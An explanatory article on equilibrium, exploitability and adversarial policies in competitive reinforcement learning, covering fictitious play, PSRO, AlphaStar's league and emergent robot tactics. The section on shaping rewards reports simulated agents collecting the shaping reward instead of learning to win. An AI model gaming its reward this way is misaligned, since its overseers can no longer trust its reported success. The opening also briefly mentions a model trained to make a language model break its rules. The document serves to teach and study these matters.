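# Adversarial policies and equilibrium strategies in competitive multi-agent games

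## Competitive games, equilibrium and exploitability

A competitive multi-agent game is a task in which two or more decision-makers act in the same environment and one can succeed only at another's expense. Examples include Go, poker, a race between two robots for opposite ends of a field, and a contest between a language model and a second model trained to make it break its rules. Software agents mostly learn such games by playing many times against other agents, and some have become stronger than any human player. But an agent that beats every ordinary opponent may still lose to an adversarial policy, which is trained to beat that one fixed agent while playing within the rules. In game theory, an equilibrium strategy is one that an opponent cannot exploit, and exploitability measures how much an opponent can exploit any other strategy.

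In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and reward. At each step it observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward, which the designer has chosen so that a high total means the task was done well. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. The agent aims to maximise the expected sum of rewards, where a reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Littman pointed out in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent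 reinforcement learning* (1994) that this model can include any other player only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. The model therefore poorly describes an opponent who is also learning.

### The two-player Markov game

In a Markov game, both players choose actions. As Renault (2019) describes in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, both players know the current state, and each picks an action without seeing the other's choice. The state and the two actions determine the rewards and the probability distribution from which the next state is drawn. The players see the result and choose again. Formally, the game consists of a set of states, an action set for each player, a transition function P(s′ | s, a, b) and a reward function for each player. Game theorists call this a stochastic game. Shapley (1953) introduced it in *Stochastic Games*, and Littman's paper brought it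 into machine learning four decades later. The game reduces to a Markov decision process if one player has only one action available, and to a table of payoffs if there is only one state.

The touchdown game that Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built for *Turning Safety into Competence* is a physical example. Two four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3.0 metre field, and each tries to reach the other's line first. The state is the physical condition of both robots, and the transition function is the physics that determines how that condition changes from one moment to the next. A policy takes in 62 numbers describing the situation and outputs 12 that make up its action. The reward is +1 for reaching the line first and −1 if the opponent does. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses immediately.

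A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is the other's loss, so their rewards add up to zero at every step. The game then needs only one reward function, which one player maximises and the other minimises. Whether a game is zero-sum depends on its rules, sometimes on minor details. In the touchdown game, both robots can break the rules in the same collision. If both then lost, the payoffs would add up to −2, and the opponents would share an interest in avoiding collisions. Wu and colleagues therefore hold exactly one robot responsible for each collision, the one moving faster towards the other, and prove that the game is zero-sum under this rule.

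Draws and games that run out of time also need a score. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020), a study of how to find a game-playing agent's worst-case opponent, counts a win as 1, a loss as 0 and a draw in chess as 0.5. These payoffs add up to 1 instead of 0, but this doesn't affect how anyone should play, because subtracting a half from each makes them add up to 0. A time limit does affect play. In the version of the touchdown game where one robot only attacks and the other only defends, the attacker has to reach its target before time runs out, so delay helps the defender.

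### Best responses and the value of a game

Suppose an attacker can either run straight at the line (Rush) or fake to one side (Feint), and a defender can either keep its position (Hold) or commit forward (Lunge). Both choose once, at the same time. The numbers below are invented for illustration and give the attacker's chance of winning; otherwise the defender wins.

| | Hold | Lunge |
|---|---|---|
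| Rush | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Feint | 0.3 | 0.8 |

A best response is the policy that does best against a given opponent policy. Against a defender who always holds, the attacker's best response is Rush, since 0.6 beats 0.3. Against one who always lunges, it is Feint. The defender does better when these numbers are lower, so its best response is Lunge against constant rushing and Hold against constant feinting. The best responses therefore form a cycle from Rush to Lunge to Feint to Hold and back to Rush, and an opponent can exploit any player who always makes the same move.

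Randomising gets round this. Let the attacker rush with probability p and feint the rest of the time. Its winning chance is then

- against Hold: 0.6p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.3p
- against Lunge: 0.2p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.6p

A defender who knows p will choose whichever expression is smaller. The first expression rises with p and the second falls, so the smaller one is largest where the two are equal. Setting 0.3 + 0.3p = 0.8 − 0.6p gives p = 5/9. An attacker who rushes with that probability has a 7/15 chance of winning, or about 0.467, whatever the defender does.

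The defender can do the same calculation. If the defender holds with probability q, the attacker's chance is 0.2 + 0.4q if it rushes and 0.8 − 0.5q if it feints. These are equal at q = 2/3, where the chance is again 7/15. So the attacker can guarantee itself 7/15, and the defender can guarantee that the attacker gets no more.

That pair of mixtures is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defines equilibrium using best responses. One set of strategies "counters" a second if each strategy in the first is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second, and an equilibrium is a set that counters itself. Nash used a fixed-point theorem to prove that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if the players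 may randomise.

The number 7/15 is the game value, the payoff that each side of a two-player zero-sum game can guarantee itself with equilibrium play (7/15 for the attacker, and so 8/15 for the defender). That the two guarantees meet is the content of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. In symbols, with J for the attacker's payoff, x for its policy and y for the defender's,

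max over x of min over y of J(x, y) = min over y of max over x of J(x, y) = v.

On the left the attacker commits first and the defender replies; on the right the defender commits first. Without randomisation the order matters. An attacker who had to announce a single move would choose Feint and win 0.3 of the time, while a defender in the same position would choose Hold and let the attacker win 0.6 of the time. Randomising closes this gap completely, so a player can publish its equilibrium probabilities in advance and lose nothing, as long as the move it draws stays secret. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2018), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, quote a result of Shapley and Snow that the value of any payoff table is the determinant of some square part of it, divided by the sum of that part's cofactors. For the table above, that part is the whole table, and the value is 0.42/0.9,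 or 7/15.

Randomness is necessary here because the players move simultaneously. Littman notes that in games with alternating turns and no hidden information, such as backgammon or tic-tac-toe, some deterministic policy does at least as well as the best random one. The same is true of Go and chess, so failing to randomize its moves cannot be why a program loses at those games.

### Games that last many steps

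Few games end after one choice. Shapley's 1953 result extends the minimax theorem to Markov games, and the idea behind it is to treat every state as a small payoff table of its own. Each cell of the table holds the immediate reward for that pair of actions plus the discounted value of wherever the game goes next:

v(s) = val [ r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) v(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and "val" stands for the value of the table with one row for each action a and one column for each action b. The equation looks circular, since v appears on both sides. But discounting shrinks the influence of later states at each step, and exactly one set of values satisfies the equation for all states together. The 0.6 and 0.2 in the attacker's table could themselves be values of this kind, each summing up a long chase that follows the first move.

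The theorem applies to games with finitely many states and actions and, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Stochastic game* puts it, a non-zero probability of ending at every step, whatever the players do. Discounting has the same mathematical effect as a constant chance of stopping. Every such game has a value, and both players have optimal stationary strategies, which depend only on the current state and not on the time or the history of play.

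Renault shows that with a fixed time limit, however, optimal play may depend on the step number as well as the state. One of the small games in the tutorial, which illustrates this, can be read as a contest between an attacker and a defender who each choose to wait or move. If both wait, they choose again at the next step. If exactly one moves, the attacker collects a point for that step and for every remaining step. If both move, the attacker gets nothing for the rest of the game. Working backwards from the end shows that the attacker should wait with probability 1/2 when one step is left, 4/7 when two are left and 21/34 (about 0.62) when three are left, so it should wait less often as time runs out. If the game instead has no fixed limit but a 1% chance of stopping after each step, the attacker should wait with probability 10/11 at every step. A policy that cannot observe the clock can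 therefore play the second version optimally, but not the first.

Littman observes that some undiscounted Markov games have no optimal strategy, because it is best to postpone risky actions indefinitely, and that a discount gives players an incentive to try to win sooner.

The theorem does not automatically extend to real robots, because their positions and actions vary continuously and some zero-sum games with infinitely many actions have no value. Wu and colleagues therefore rely on the standard minimax assumptions to obtain a value for the touchdown game. I would not worry much about that step. The larger problem is that an equilibrium can exist without training finding a neural network that plays it. Whether training finds one depends on how it searches.

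### Exploitability

A policy that is not an equilibrium policy has some opponent against which it gets less than the game value. Its exploitability is the size of the shortfall against the worst such opponent:

exploitability of π = v − min over π′ of J(π, π′).

Here v is the game value for the side that π plays, and J(π, π′) is that side's payoff when the opponent plays π′. Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero for an equilibrium policy.

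In the example, the value of the game to the defender is 8/15. A defender who always lunges does worst against an attacker who always feints, winning only 0.2 of its games, so its exploitability is 8/15 − 3/15 = 1/3. A defender who always holds does worst against constant rushing, winning 0.4, so its exploitability is 8/15 − 6/15 = 2/15. Choosing between the two by coin toss reduces exploitability further, to 1/12, because the defender still wins 0.45 against the best reply, Feint. If a win scored +1 and a loss −1, these exploitabilities would double, so exploitabilities from different games, or from different papers about one game, are comparable only when the payoffs are on the same scale.

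Authors also differ over whose shortfall they report. Timbers and colleagues average the shortfalls of the two sides' policies. The game value cancels out when the shortfalls are added, so they don't need to know it. Suppose an attacker always rushes and a defender always holds. A best-responding attacker wins 0.6 against that defender, and a best-responding defender wins 0.8 against that attacker. These add up to 1.4, whereas the winnings of two equilibrium players add up to 1. The difference of 0.4 is the sum of the two shortfalls, 4/15 and 2/15.

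Finding the worst-case opponent is the hard part, although in principle it is an ordinary learning problem. Once one player's policy is fixed, its choices act as another source of chance, and the game becomes a Markov decision process for the other player. In *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020) write out this process, in which the new transition probabilities are the old ones averaged over the fixed player's actions, weighted by how often it chooses each, and the rewards are averaged the same way. Computing an exact best response requires a pass through the entire game tree. By the figures Timbers and colleagues give, that is barely feasible for a form of two-player poker with about 10^14 decision points, and infeasible for Go with about 10^170. Researchers instead train an opponent against the frozen policy and measure how much it wins. The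 result is a lower bound on exploitability, because any weakness the trained opponent finds is real, but a better opponent might find weaknesses it missed.

Littman's 1994 paper already contains an experiment of this form. It used a toy version of football on a four-by-five grid, in which both players move at once and a player who runs into the other loses the ball. Littman trained two policies with Q-learning, a standard method that learns how good each action is in each state, and two with minimax-Q, a variant that assumes the opponent will make the most damaging move. For each method, one policy trained against an opponent that moved at random and the other trained in self-play. Self-play means training an agent against current or past copies of itself, or against a partner that learns alongside it. Here it was a learning partner of identical design. All four policies beat the random player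 in more than 99% of games. The Q-learner trained against random play looked best on this test, finishing 11,300 games in 100,000 steps, compared with 6,500 and 7,200 for the two minimax-Q policies. The Q-learner trained in self-play had the best record against a hand-written opponent, winning 76% of games.

Littman then froze each policy and trained a challenger against it. Neither Q-learner scored a goal against its challenger. The minimax policies still won 35% and 37.5% of their games, though equilibrium play would secure 50% in a symmetric game. The Q-learners failed mainly for the reason shown in the Rush and Feint table. Q-learning produces deterministic policies, and in this game every deterministic attack has a perfect defence. Matches against the random or hand-written player would not have revealed this weakness.

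Timbers and colleagues found the same kind of discrepancy in Leduc poker, a miniature poker game in which exact best responses are computable. They trained an agent with A2C, a common reinforcement learning method, and matched it against a policy from CFR+, an algorithm that approaches equilibrium in such games. The agent lost 0.72 points a game. A perfect best response would have won 2.39 points a game from it, averaged over the two seats, slightly more than the 2.37 it would win from a player acting at random. A near-equilibrium opponent is a weak test because it plays safe and is not tailored to the agent's particular mistakes. The opponent that Timbers and colleagues trained to exploit those mistakes won 2.23 points a game.

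Exploitability also has a limitation, which is that it doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. In an example from Timbers and colleagues, a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because each has an opponent that beats it every time, even though the first program is clearly better. Timbers and colleagues suggest also looking at how hard the weakness is to find, for instance by measuring how much training the opponent needs before it starts to win. This second measure is useful whenever a strong agent turns out to be beatable.

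### What equilibrium play does not promise

An equilibrium policy secures the game value but does not aim for the largest win over a weak opponent. If the defender in the example always lunges, the equilibrium attacker still rushes in five games out of nine and wins 7/15 of all games, while always feinting would win 0.8. The difference, 1/3, is the exploitability of constant lunging. In games with more actions, an equilibrium player does profit from some blunders that no sensible opponent would ever mix in, but it does nothing to seek them out. Switching to constant feinting is risky, because a defender who notices and starts to hold will cut the attacker's winning chance to 0.3. Littman describes the minimax standard as preferring conservative strategies that can force a draw against anyone over daring ones that win a great deal from some opponents and lose a great deal to others. Which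 is better depends on who the opponents will be and whether they can adapt.

The guarantee holds only in two-player zero-sum games. Nash notes in his paper that a player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium of such a game, but can differ between equilibria in other games. DiGiovanni and Zell (2021), in *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning*, use the Stag Hunt to show what can go wrong in these other games. Two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can only catch together, and a rabbit, which either can catch alone. Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting rabbits, though the second gives each hunter only a fraction of what the first would. A hunter who goes for the stag gets nothing if the other goes for a rabbit, so this equilibrium strategy does not guarantee even the rabbit that the hunter could have caught alone.

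With three players, the guarantee fails even when the payoffs add up to zero. Equilibria still exist, and *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* credits Fink with extending the existence of stationary equilibria to Markov games with many players and arbitrary payoffs. But suppose three players each show heads or tails, and whenever one differs from the other two, it pays each of them 1. If all three toss fair coins, everyone expects 0 and no one gains by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. If two of them instead show heads every time, the third, still tossing its coin as the equilibrium prescribes, is the odd one out in half the rounds and loses 1 per round on average. The other two need not have communicated for this to happen.

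## How training searches for an equilibrium

Solving two equations gave the equilibrium for Rush and Feint. Nobody can write down such equations for a boxing robot or a StarCraft player, so researchers search for an equilibrium by training a policy to improve repeatedly against some opponent. The main methods differ in which opponent they use.

### Training against the latest opponent

The simplest choice is the most recent version of the agent itself. Rock-paper-scissors shows how this can fail. Let a win count 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The only equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, and the game value is 0. Suppose the first agent always plays rock, and each round of training produces an exact best response to the agent before it:

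1. The best response to rock is paper.
2. The best response to paper is scissors.
3. The best response to scissors is rock, so training is back where it began.

Each new agent wins every game against its predecessor, but the fourth agent is identical to the first. A chart of those win rates would look like steady progress even though every agent in the sequence is as exploitable as a policy can be. The agents cycle because the game is non-transitive, meaning A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A.

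Smaller learning steps don't solve the problem. If one player plays rock slightly too often, the other gains by shifting towards paper, which makes scissors more attractive to the first player, and so on. When Zhong and colleagues ran this kind of self-play on rock-paper-scissors and the two-move game Matching Pennies, the players' probabilities circled the equilibrium without settling on it. The known convergence proof for this procedure requires the payoff to be strictly curved in each player's policy. In a game defined by a payoff table, the payoff is linear in each player's probabilities, so the proof does not apply.

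### Answering the average of the past

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player chooses a best response to the opponent's average behaviour so far. Let both players start with rock and, when two moves are equally good, take the one they have not just played. The two then make identical choices:

| Rounds | Move in these rounds | Rock, paper, scissors played so far | Best opponent's gain per game against the average |
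|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2–3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | 1/3 |
| 4–6 | Scissors | 1, 2, 3 | 1/6 |
| 7–9 | Rock | 4, 2, 3 | 1/9 |
| 10–12 | Paper | 4, 5, 3 | 1/12 |

The moves still cycle in the same order, but the number of times each has been played evens out. After n rounds, the exploitability of the average strategy is 1/n, while a player's current move loses every game to the right reply. An engineer who deploys the latest policy instead of the average therefore gets none of the benefit.

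Robinson proved in 1951 that players' average strategies in fictitious play converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games (recounted in Heinrich and Silver, 2016, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*). DiGiovanni and Zell note that in other games even the average strategies may not converge.

Policies stored as lists of counts are easy to average, but neural networks are harder because averaging two networks' weights does not average their behaviour. Heinrich and Silver's method, neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), gives each agent two networks. The first uses Q-learning on recent games to learn a best response to the other agents. The second learns the agent's average policy by imitating the moves the first has made throughout training. The agent stores those moves by reservoir sampling, which gives every past move the same chance of being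 in memory.

Before each training game, each agent picks its best-response network with a small probability, 0.1 in the main experiment, and its average network otherwise. If all agents played only their average networks, the best-response networks would train against the right opponents, but no agent would play the best-response moves that the average networks are trained to imitate.

In Leduc poker, the miniature game in which exploitability can be computed, NFSP reduced exploitability to 0.06, and larger networks did better. When Heinrich and Silver replaced the reservoir with a window of recent moves, learning diverged, probably because an average over recent moves is close to the latest policy. When they raised the probability of using the best-response network to 0.5, exploitability stopped falling. In limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker that people play, NFSP came close to the best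 programs of the time, which were superhuman and relied on expert knowledge of the game.

### Keeping the policies separate

An NFSP agent compresses its whole history into one network. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, instead store every trained policy in a policy pool, one pool per player. They call the method policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. It treats each complete policy as a single move in a small table game, and repeats four steps:

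1. Play each policy in one pool against each policy in the other many times, and write the average results in a payoff table.
2. Solve the table, which gives each player a mixture over its own pool.
3. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the other player's mixture.
4. Add the new policies to the pools.

If both pools start with only rock, the best response is paper. Once each pool contains rock and paper, the solution of the table is to play paper every time, and the best response to that is scissors. With all three moves in the pools, the solution is to play each a third of the time. No response gains anything against that mix, so the procedure stops. PSRO trains the same policies in the same order as latest-opponent training, but it reaches the equilibrium because it keeps them all and solves for how often to play each one.

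Step 2 can use other weights. Putting all the weight on the newest policy turns PSRO back into latest-opponent training, and equal weights give fictitious play. Equilibrium weights give double oracle, an older algorithm for table games. Lanctot and colleagues argue that equilibrium weights give the new policy no practice in situations that equilibrium play never reaches, so they give every policy in the pool a minimum weight.

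### Exact and learned best responses

In a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, double oracle with exact best responses always ends at an equilibrium. If neither player's best response improves on the value of the table, nobody can exploit the mixtures, even with strategies outside the pools. If one does, it is not yet in the pool, and the algorithm adds it. This can happen only finitely many times, although the number may be enormous. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, count more than 10^567 distinct deterministic strategies for tic-tac-toe. Double oracle is useful only because many games have equilibria that mix a few strategies, so a small pool may be enough.

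The responses do not all have to be exact. PSRO still converges in the limit if it keeps adding policies that are not already in its population, according to *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022). A similar extension of fictitious play lets players use approximate best responses as long as the errors shrink to zero.

The guarantees in these theorems do not carry over to neural networks because, as *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) points out, reinforcement learning may not find a good response, especially in complex tasks. A trained opponent therefore gives only a lower bound on exploitability. If a new policy fails to beat the mixture, the mixture may still be far from an equilibrium, so researchers cannot be sure when to stop training.

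Another approach is to make the latest policy converge, which makes averaging unnecessary. Zhong and colleagues train several agents side by side and match each with the opponent in the group that currently does best against it. They prove that the latest policies then approach an equilibrium if the payoff is convex in one player's policy and concave in the other's, but acknowledge that neural network policies may not meet this condition. DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, is also designed to make the policy itself converge. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) notes that PSRO loses its guarantee, even with exact responses, in games with more than two players or with payoffs that do not sum to zero.

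### Pairings that nobody simulates

Filling in the payoff table takes a lot of computation. With 20 policies on each side, the table has 400 entries, each an average over many games, and one more policy per side adds another 41. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these simulations as the method's main use of computing time. One way to reduce it is to simulate some pairings and predict the rest.

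*Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, September 2026) studies that saving in contests between a network's attacker and its defender. The program describes each policy by a fingerprint, such as a summary of how the policy acts in a fixed set of test situations. A model then predicts the missing payoffs from the fingerprints and the results so far.

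They prove a limit on such methods. For any deterministic rule that selects pairings using only the fingerprints and the results so far, and any budget smaller than the full table, there is a game in which the rule never simulates a certain policy in the attacker's pool. That policy has the same fingerprint as a weak one but a much higher payoff. The resulting solution is exploitable by an amount that depends on the game, not the budget.

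The proof starts from a game in which the dangerous policy is a copy of the weak one. Lanier and colleagues run the rule and find an attacker policy that it never simulates, enlarging the pool if necessary to ensure there is one. They then replace that policy with the dangerous one. The fingerprints and the results the rule looked up are unchanged, so it makes the same choices and never simulates the dangerous policy. This shows that such games exist, not that they are common. The remedy is to choose some pairings at random, which eventually reaches every pairing.

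A companion result shows that it is enough to simulate every policy in each side's pool against every policy that the other side's solution uses. Errors in the other entries then cannot affect how much any policy in the pools can exploit the solution, so the only remaining errors come from sampling noise and any inaccuracy in solving the table. With n policies per side, of which each solution uses s, this requires 2ns − s² entries. For pools of 21, that is 80 of the 441 entries if each solution uses two policies, and 360 if each uses twelve.

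Lanier and colleagues tested both cases, simulating at most 5% of the table in each of twelve PSRO rounds. In the game with two policies per solution, exploitability ended at 0.024 of the payoff range, compared with 0.036 when they simulated the whole table, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the game with twelve policies per solution, a version of the military allocation game Colonel Blotto, simulating less of the table raised final exploitability from 0.045 to 0.082.

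### The spinning top

The pool size needed depends on how much of the game is cyclic. Czarnecki and colleagues propose that games people enjoy playing share a shape, which they compare to a spinning top. Height represents overall strength, and the width at each height represents the number of strategies of about that strength that beat one another in cycles. The top is widest in the middle and narrow at both ends because there are few ways to play extremely well and few ways to lose to everyone.

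"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that cycles among strategies of intermediate skill can be extremely long. Suppose each player can transmit n bits of information through its moves while both a win and a loss are still possible. A strategy can use those moves to announce an identity number, read the opponent's number, look up in a fixed table which of the two should win, and then play to produce that result. Since the table can contain anything, any pattern of wins and losses among 2^n strategies occurs somewhere in the game. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 such strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits and so contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. These strategies often lose on purpose, and no serious player would use them, so the theorem doesn't show that a trained agent is likely to meet such opponents, only that the rules permit them.

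Czarnecki and colleagues also show why a pool helps. They sort strategies into groups. The top group contains the strategies used in the equilibrium mixture over all strategies, the next group contains those used in the equilibrium over the remainder, and so on down. If a pool contains one complete group, any new policy that beats every member of the pool must belong to a higher group. This is because a group's equilibrium mixture never loses on average to a strategy from that group or a lower one, so no such strategy can beat every member of the group. The groups are small near the narrow tip, so an agent that starts out strong, for instance by imitating human experts, should need fewer opponents.

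To test this, they built payoff tables for several games, mostly from about 1,000 tree-search programs per game, including some that tried to lose. Games that people play, such as Connect Four and 3 × 3 Go, had the predicted shape. The researchers then simulated training with pools of various sizes, always replacing the oldest policy with the weakest one that beat the pool on average. Training cycled when the pool was small, but above a critical size it reached the strongest policies in almost every experiment. Games that theorists had invented behaved differently, as the Disc game cycled at every pool size and in Blotto the groups kept growing with strength. *JiangJun* (2023), a study of Xiangqi (Chinese chess), found the same shape as in Connect Four and 3 × 3 Go in more than 10,000 records of online games, with the most cycling among mid-rated players.

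Strong agents can still be vulnerable to weak ones. The records and the tree-search programs are samples of general play, and neither includes policies trained to beat one particular strong agent. The theory only guarantees that a higher group won't lose to a lower one when each side plays its best mixture, so a single weak policy can still beat a single strong one. Czarnecki and colleagues mention that training sometimes produces such opponents, and give the exploiters in AlphaStar's league as an example.

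### League training

AlphaStar is DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a video game in which two players build economies and armies in real time, each as one of three races. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, first trained it to imitate 971,000 recorded human games. They then trained twelve agents for 44 days in a league. Frozen copies of the agents regularly joined the league as opponents, and there were almost 900 of them by the end. The agents had three roles:

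- **Main agents**, one for each race, are the ones meant for use. They played 35% of their games in self-play and 50% against all past players in the league. The remaining 15% were against past main agents that they could no longer beat and against past main exploiters.
- **Main exploiters**, also one for each race, trained only to beat the main agents. When one won more than 70% of its games against all three main agents, or ran out of time, a copy joined the league and the exploiter restarted from the human-imitation policy.
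- **League exploiters**, two for each race, looked for strategies that beat the whole league. They restarted only some of the time.

A main exploiter is close to an adversarial policy, except that its target goes on learning and later trains against it.

When a main agent played past opponents, it met each one with probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's probability of beating that opponent. With p = 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. Fictitious play would draw both equally often, so a rare strategy that reliably beats the agent would hardly affect its average result.

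Vinyals and colleagues compared versions of the league in a smaller setting with one map and one race. Main agents alone reached a rating of 1,540 on the Elo scale, where higher-rated players win more often. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. Training the main agents by self-play alone, instead of against their usual mixture of opponents, gave a similar rating of 1,519, but these agents forgot more. Their win rate against the past version of themselves that was hardest to beat averaged 46%, compared with 71% for agents trained on the mixture.

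The finished AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. The main exploiters did worse as training went on, which suggests that the main agents were becoming harder to exploit. This evidence is limited, because an exploiter may also fail by searching badly. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later reported that exploiters trained towards specific goals were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's exploiters. AlphaStar played its ranked games under anonymous accounts, so human opponents had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues say that those games do not directly measure how exploitable it would be under repeated play.

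### Boxing robots trained with PSRO

*X-Box* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, November 2026) applied PSRO to boxing between humanoid robots. The system controls four robot models, the G1, X2, A3 and Adam Pro, and has two levels. The lower level is a network that makes any of the four robots follow recorded human movements while keeping its balance. The researchers train this network first and then freeze it. The upper level is the boxing policy, which chooses among 17 commands: six punches, four dodges, four steps, two turns and standing idle. Each movement finishes before the next command begins.

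The boxing policies went through ten rounds of PSRO. Each entry in the payoff table is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, averaged equally over the robot-model pairings used in training. Each new policy trained against a mixture of frozen opponents. Its training reward included points for facing the opponent, keeping the right distance and varying its moves, so the policy was not strictly a best response in terms of bouts won. At the start of a real bout, X-Box draws one policy from the final mixture and uses it throughout.

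X-Box won 97.62% of 16,384 simulated bouts against RoboStriker, an earlier boxing system that applies NFSP to a continuous space of movements. This is weak evidence about boxing strategy, because in about 91% of the bouts X-Box won when RoboStriker fell over. Liu and colleagues therefore built a baseline that used NFSP instead of PSRO, with the same lower level and the same amount of training. X-Box won 63.57% of 16,384 bouts against this baseline and lost 36.35%. Since 69% of these bouts lasted to the time limit and were decided on points, the comparison does test strategy, but it doesn't test exploitability.

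Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage to keeping distinct styles separate, whereas NFSP blends them into one policy. In theory, blending need not make play worse. Heinrich and Silver give a formula that converts a mixture of whole policies into one equivalent policy that randomises at each step, but it assumes that the player remembers everything it has seen and done. The boxing policy's only input is 38 numbers that describe the current moment, so a blended policy has no record of the style it started the bout with and may drift between styles. A policy drawn from a pool keeps the same style for the whole bout.

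X-Box still lost three of the sixteen pairings of robot models:

| X-Box's robot | Baseline's robot | X-Box won | Baseline won |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | G1 | 46.29% | 53.61% |
| G1 | X2 | 42.48% | 57.42% |
| X2 | G1 | 33.40% | 66.60% |

An opponent's better body cannot explain these losses, because X-Box lost with either robot when the G1 met the X2, and both sides used the same robot in the first pairing. Liu and colleagues attribute the losses to PSRO training each policy to do well on average across opponents and bodies, since a policy can raise its average while getting worse in particular pairings. X-Box won 90.43% of its bouts when it controlled the A3 against a G1, and a gain there offsets an equal loss with the X2 in the average.

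## Attacking and defending strategies that emerge from competition

X-Box's boxing policies chose among 17 commands that the designers had defined. Other researchers give agents only a body, the rules of a contest and a reward for winning, and the agents develop blocks, feints and ambushes on their own.

### From a reward for winning to a tactic

A reward for winning doesn't specify how to win. Early in training, almost any behaviour that beats a clumsy opponent earns the reward. When the opponent improves, the same behaviour stops winning, and training starts to favour whatever beats the better opponent. The rules haven't changed, but each agent faces a new task because the other agent is part of its environment. Researchers call a series of tasks that arises this way an autocurriculum.

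Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained pairs of small drones to race in simulation and then flew them in a real hall. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing one while behind and 50 for finishing a lap first, with small penalties for crashes and abrupt turns. This rewards slightly more than winning, but it includes nothing for speed, overtaking or blocking, and the drones learned all three. A drone trained alone with the same reward never completed three laps of the harder track with obstacles. On an easier track without obstacles, it was slower than a drone rewarded for closing in on the next gate. A lone drone is always in the lead, so it has little to gain from flying faster.

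Removing the rival can show whether a tactic is a response to it. When the opponent had crashed, the drone's top speed fell from 9.9 to 8.7 metres per second, and its speed through the final gate fell from 8.3 to 5.4. Its risky flying was therefore partly a response to competition. In one real race, the leading drone took a wide line into a gate and forced its rival into the frame. With a crashed opponent, the drone flew a visibly safer line through the gate.

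### Four contests between simulated robots

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) built four contests in a physics simulator for a humanoid with 17 powered joints and a four-legged "ant" with 8.

| Contest | How to win | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal | Reach the opposite side first | Winner +1,000, loser −1,000; both −1,000 if neither arrives |
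| You Shall Not Pass | The runner must get past a blocker | Runner +1,000 and blocker −1,000 if it does; otherwise runner −1,000 and blocker +1,000, or 0 if the blocker has fallen |
| Sumo | Knock the other down or push it out of a round ring | Winner +1,000, loser −1,000; both −1,000 for a draw |
| Kick and Defend | The kicker must get a ball past a defender | Success +1,000, failure −1,000; a successful defender gets 500 more for touching the ball and 500 more for still standing |

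These games are not strictly zero-sum. In Sumo, each agent receives the same penalty for a draw as for a defeat, so a losing agent gains nothing by playing for a draw.

An untrained humanoid cannot walk, let alone score, so at first it would almost never earn the reward for winning. Bansal and colleagues therefore began with a shaping reward, which pays at every step for basics such as standing up and moving towards the goal. The agent's reward at step t was

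r_t = α s_t + (1 − α) R,

where s_t is the shaping reward and R is the result of the contest, paid only at the last step. The weight α fell steadily from 1 to 0 over roughly the first 10–15% of training. After that only the result counted.

Agents that received the shaping reward throughout training learned to collect it instead of learning to win. In Sumo they stood up and moved to the centre of the ring, and in Kick and Defend the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. Agents whose shaping reward faded during training clearly beat them.

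The agents learned tactics that no shaping reward specifically encouraged. Blockers in You Shall Not Pass learned to raise a hand, and runners then learned to duck. Sumo humanoids adopted a stable stance and used their heads to knock opponents over. In another run, one wrestler learned to charge and the other to step aside at the edge of the ring. Kickers feinted by moving quickly left and right before shooting, and similar feints appear in the robot touchdown game.

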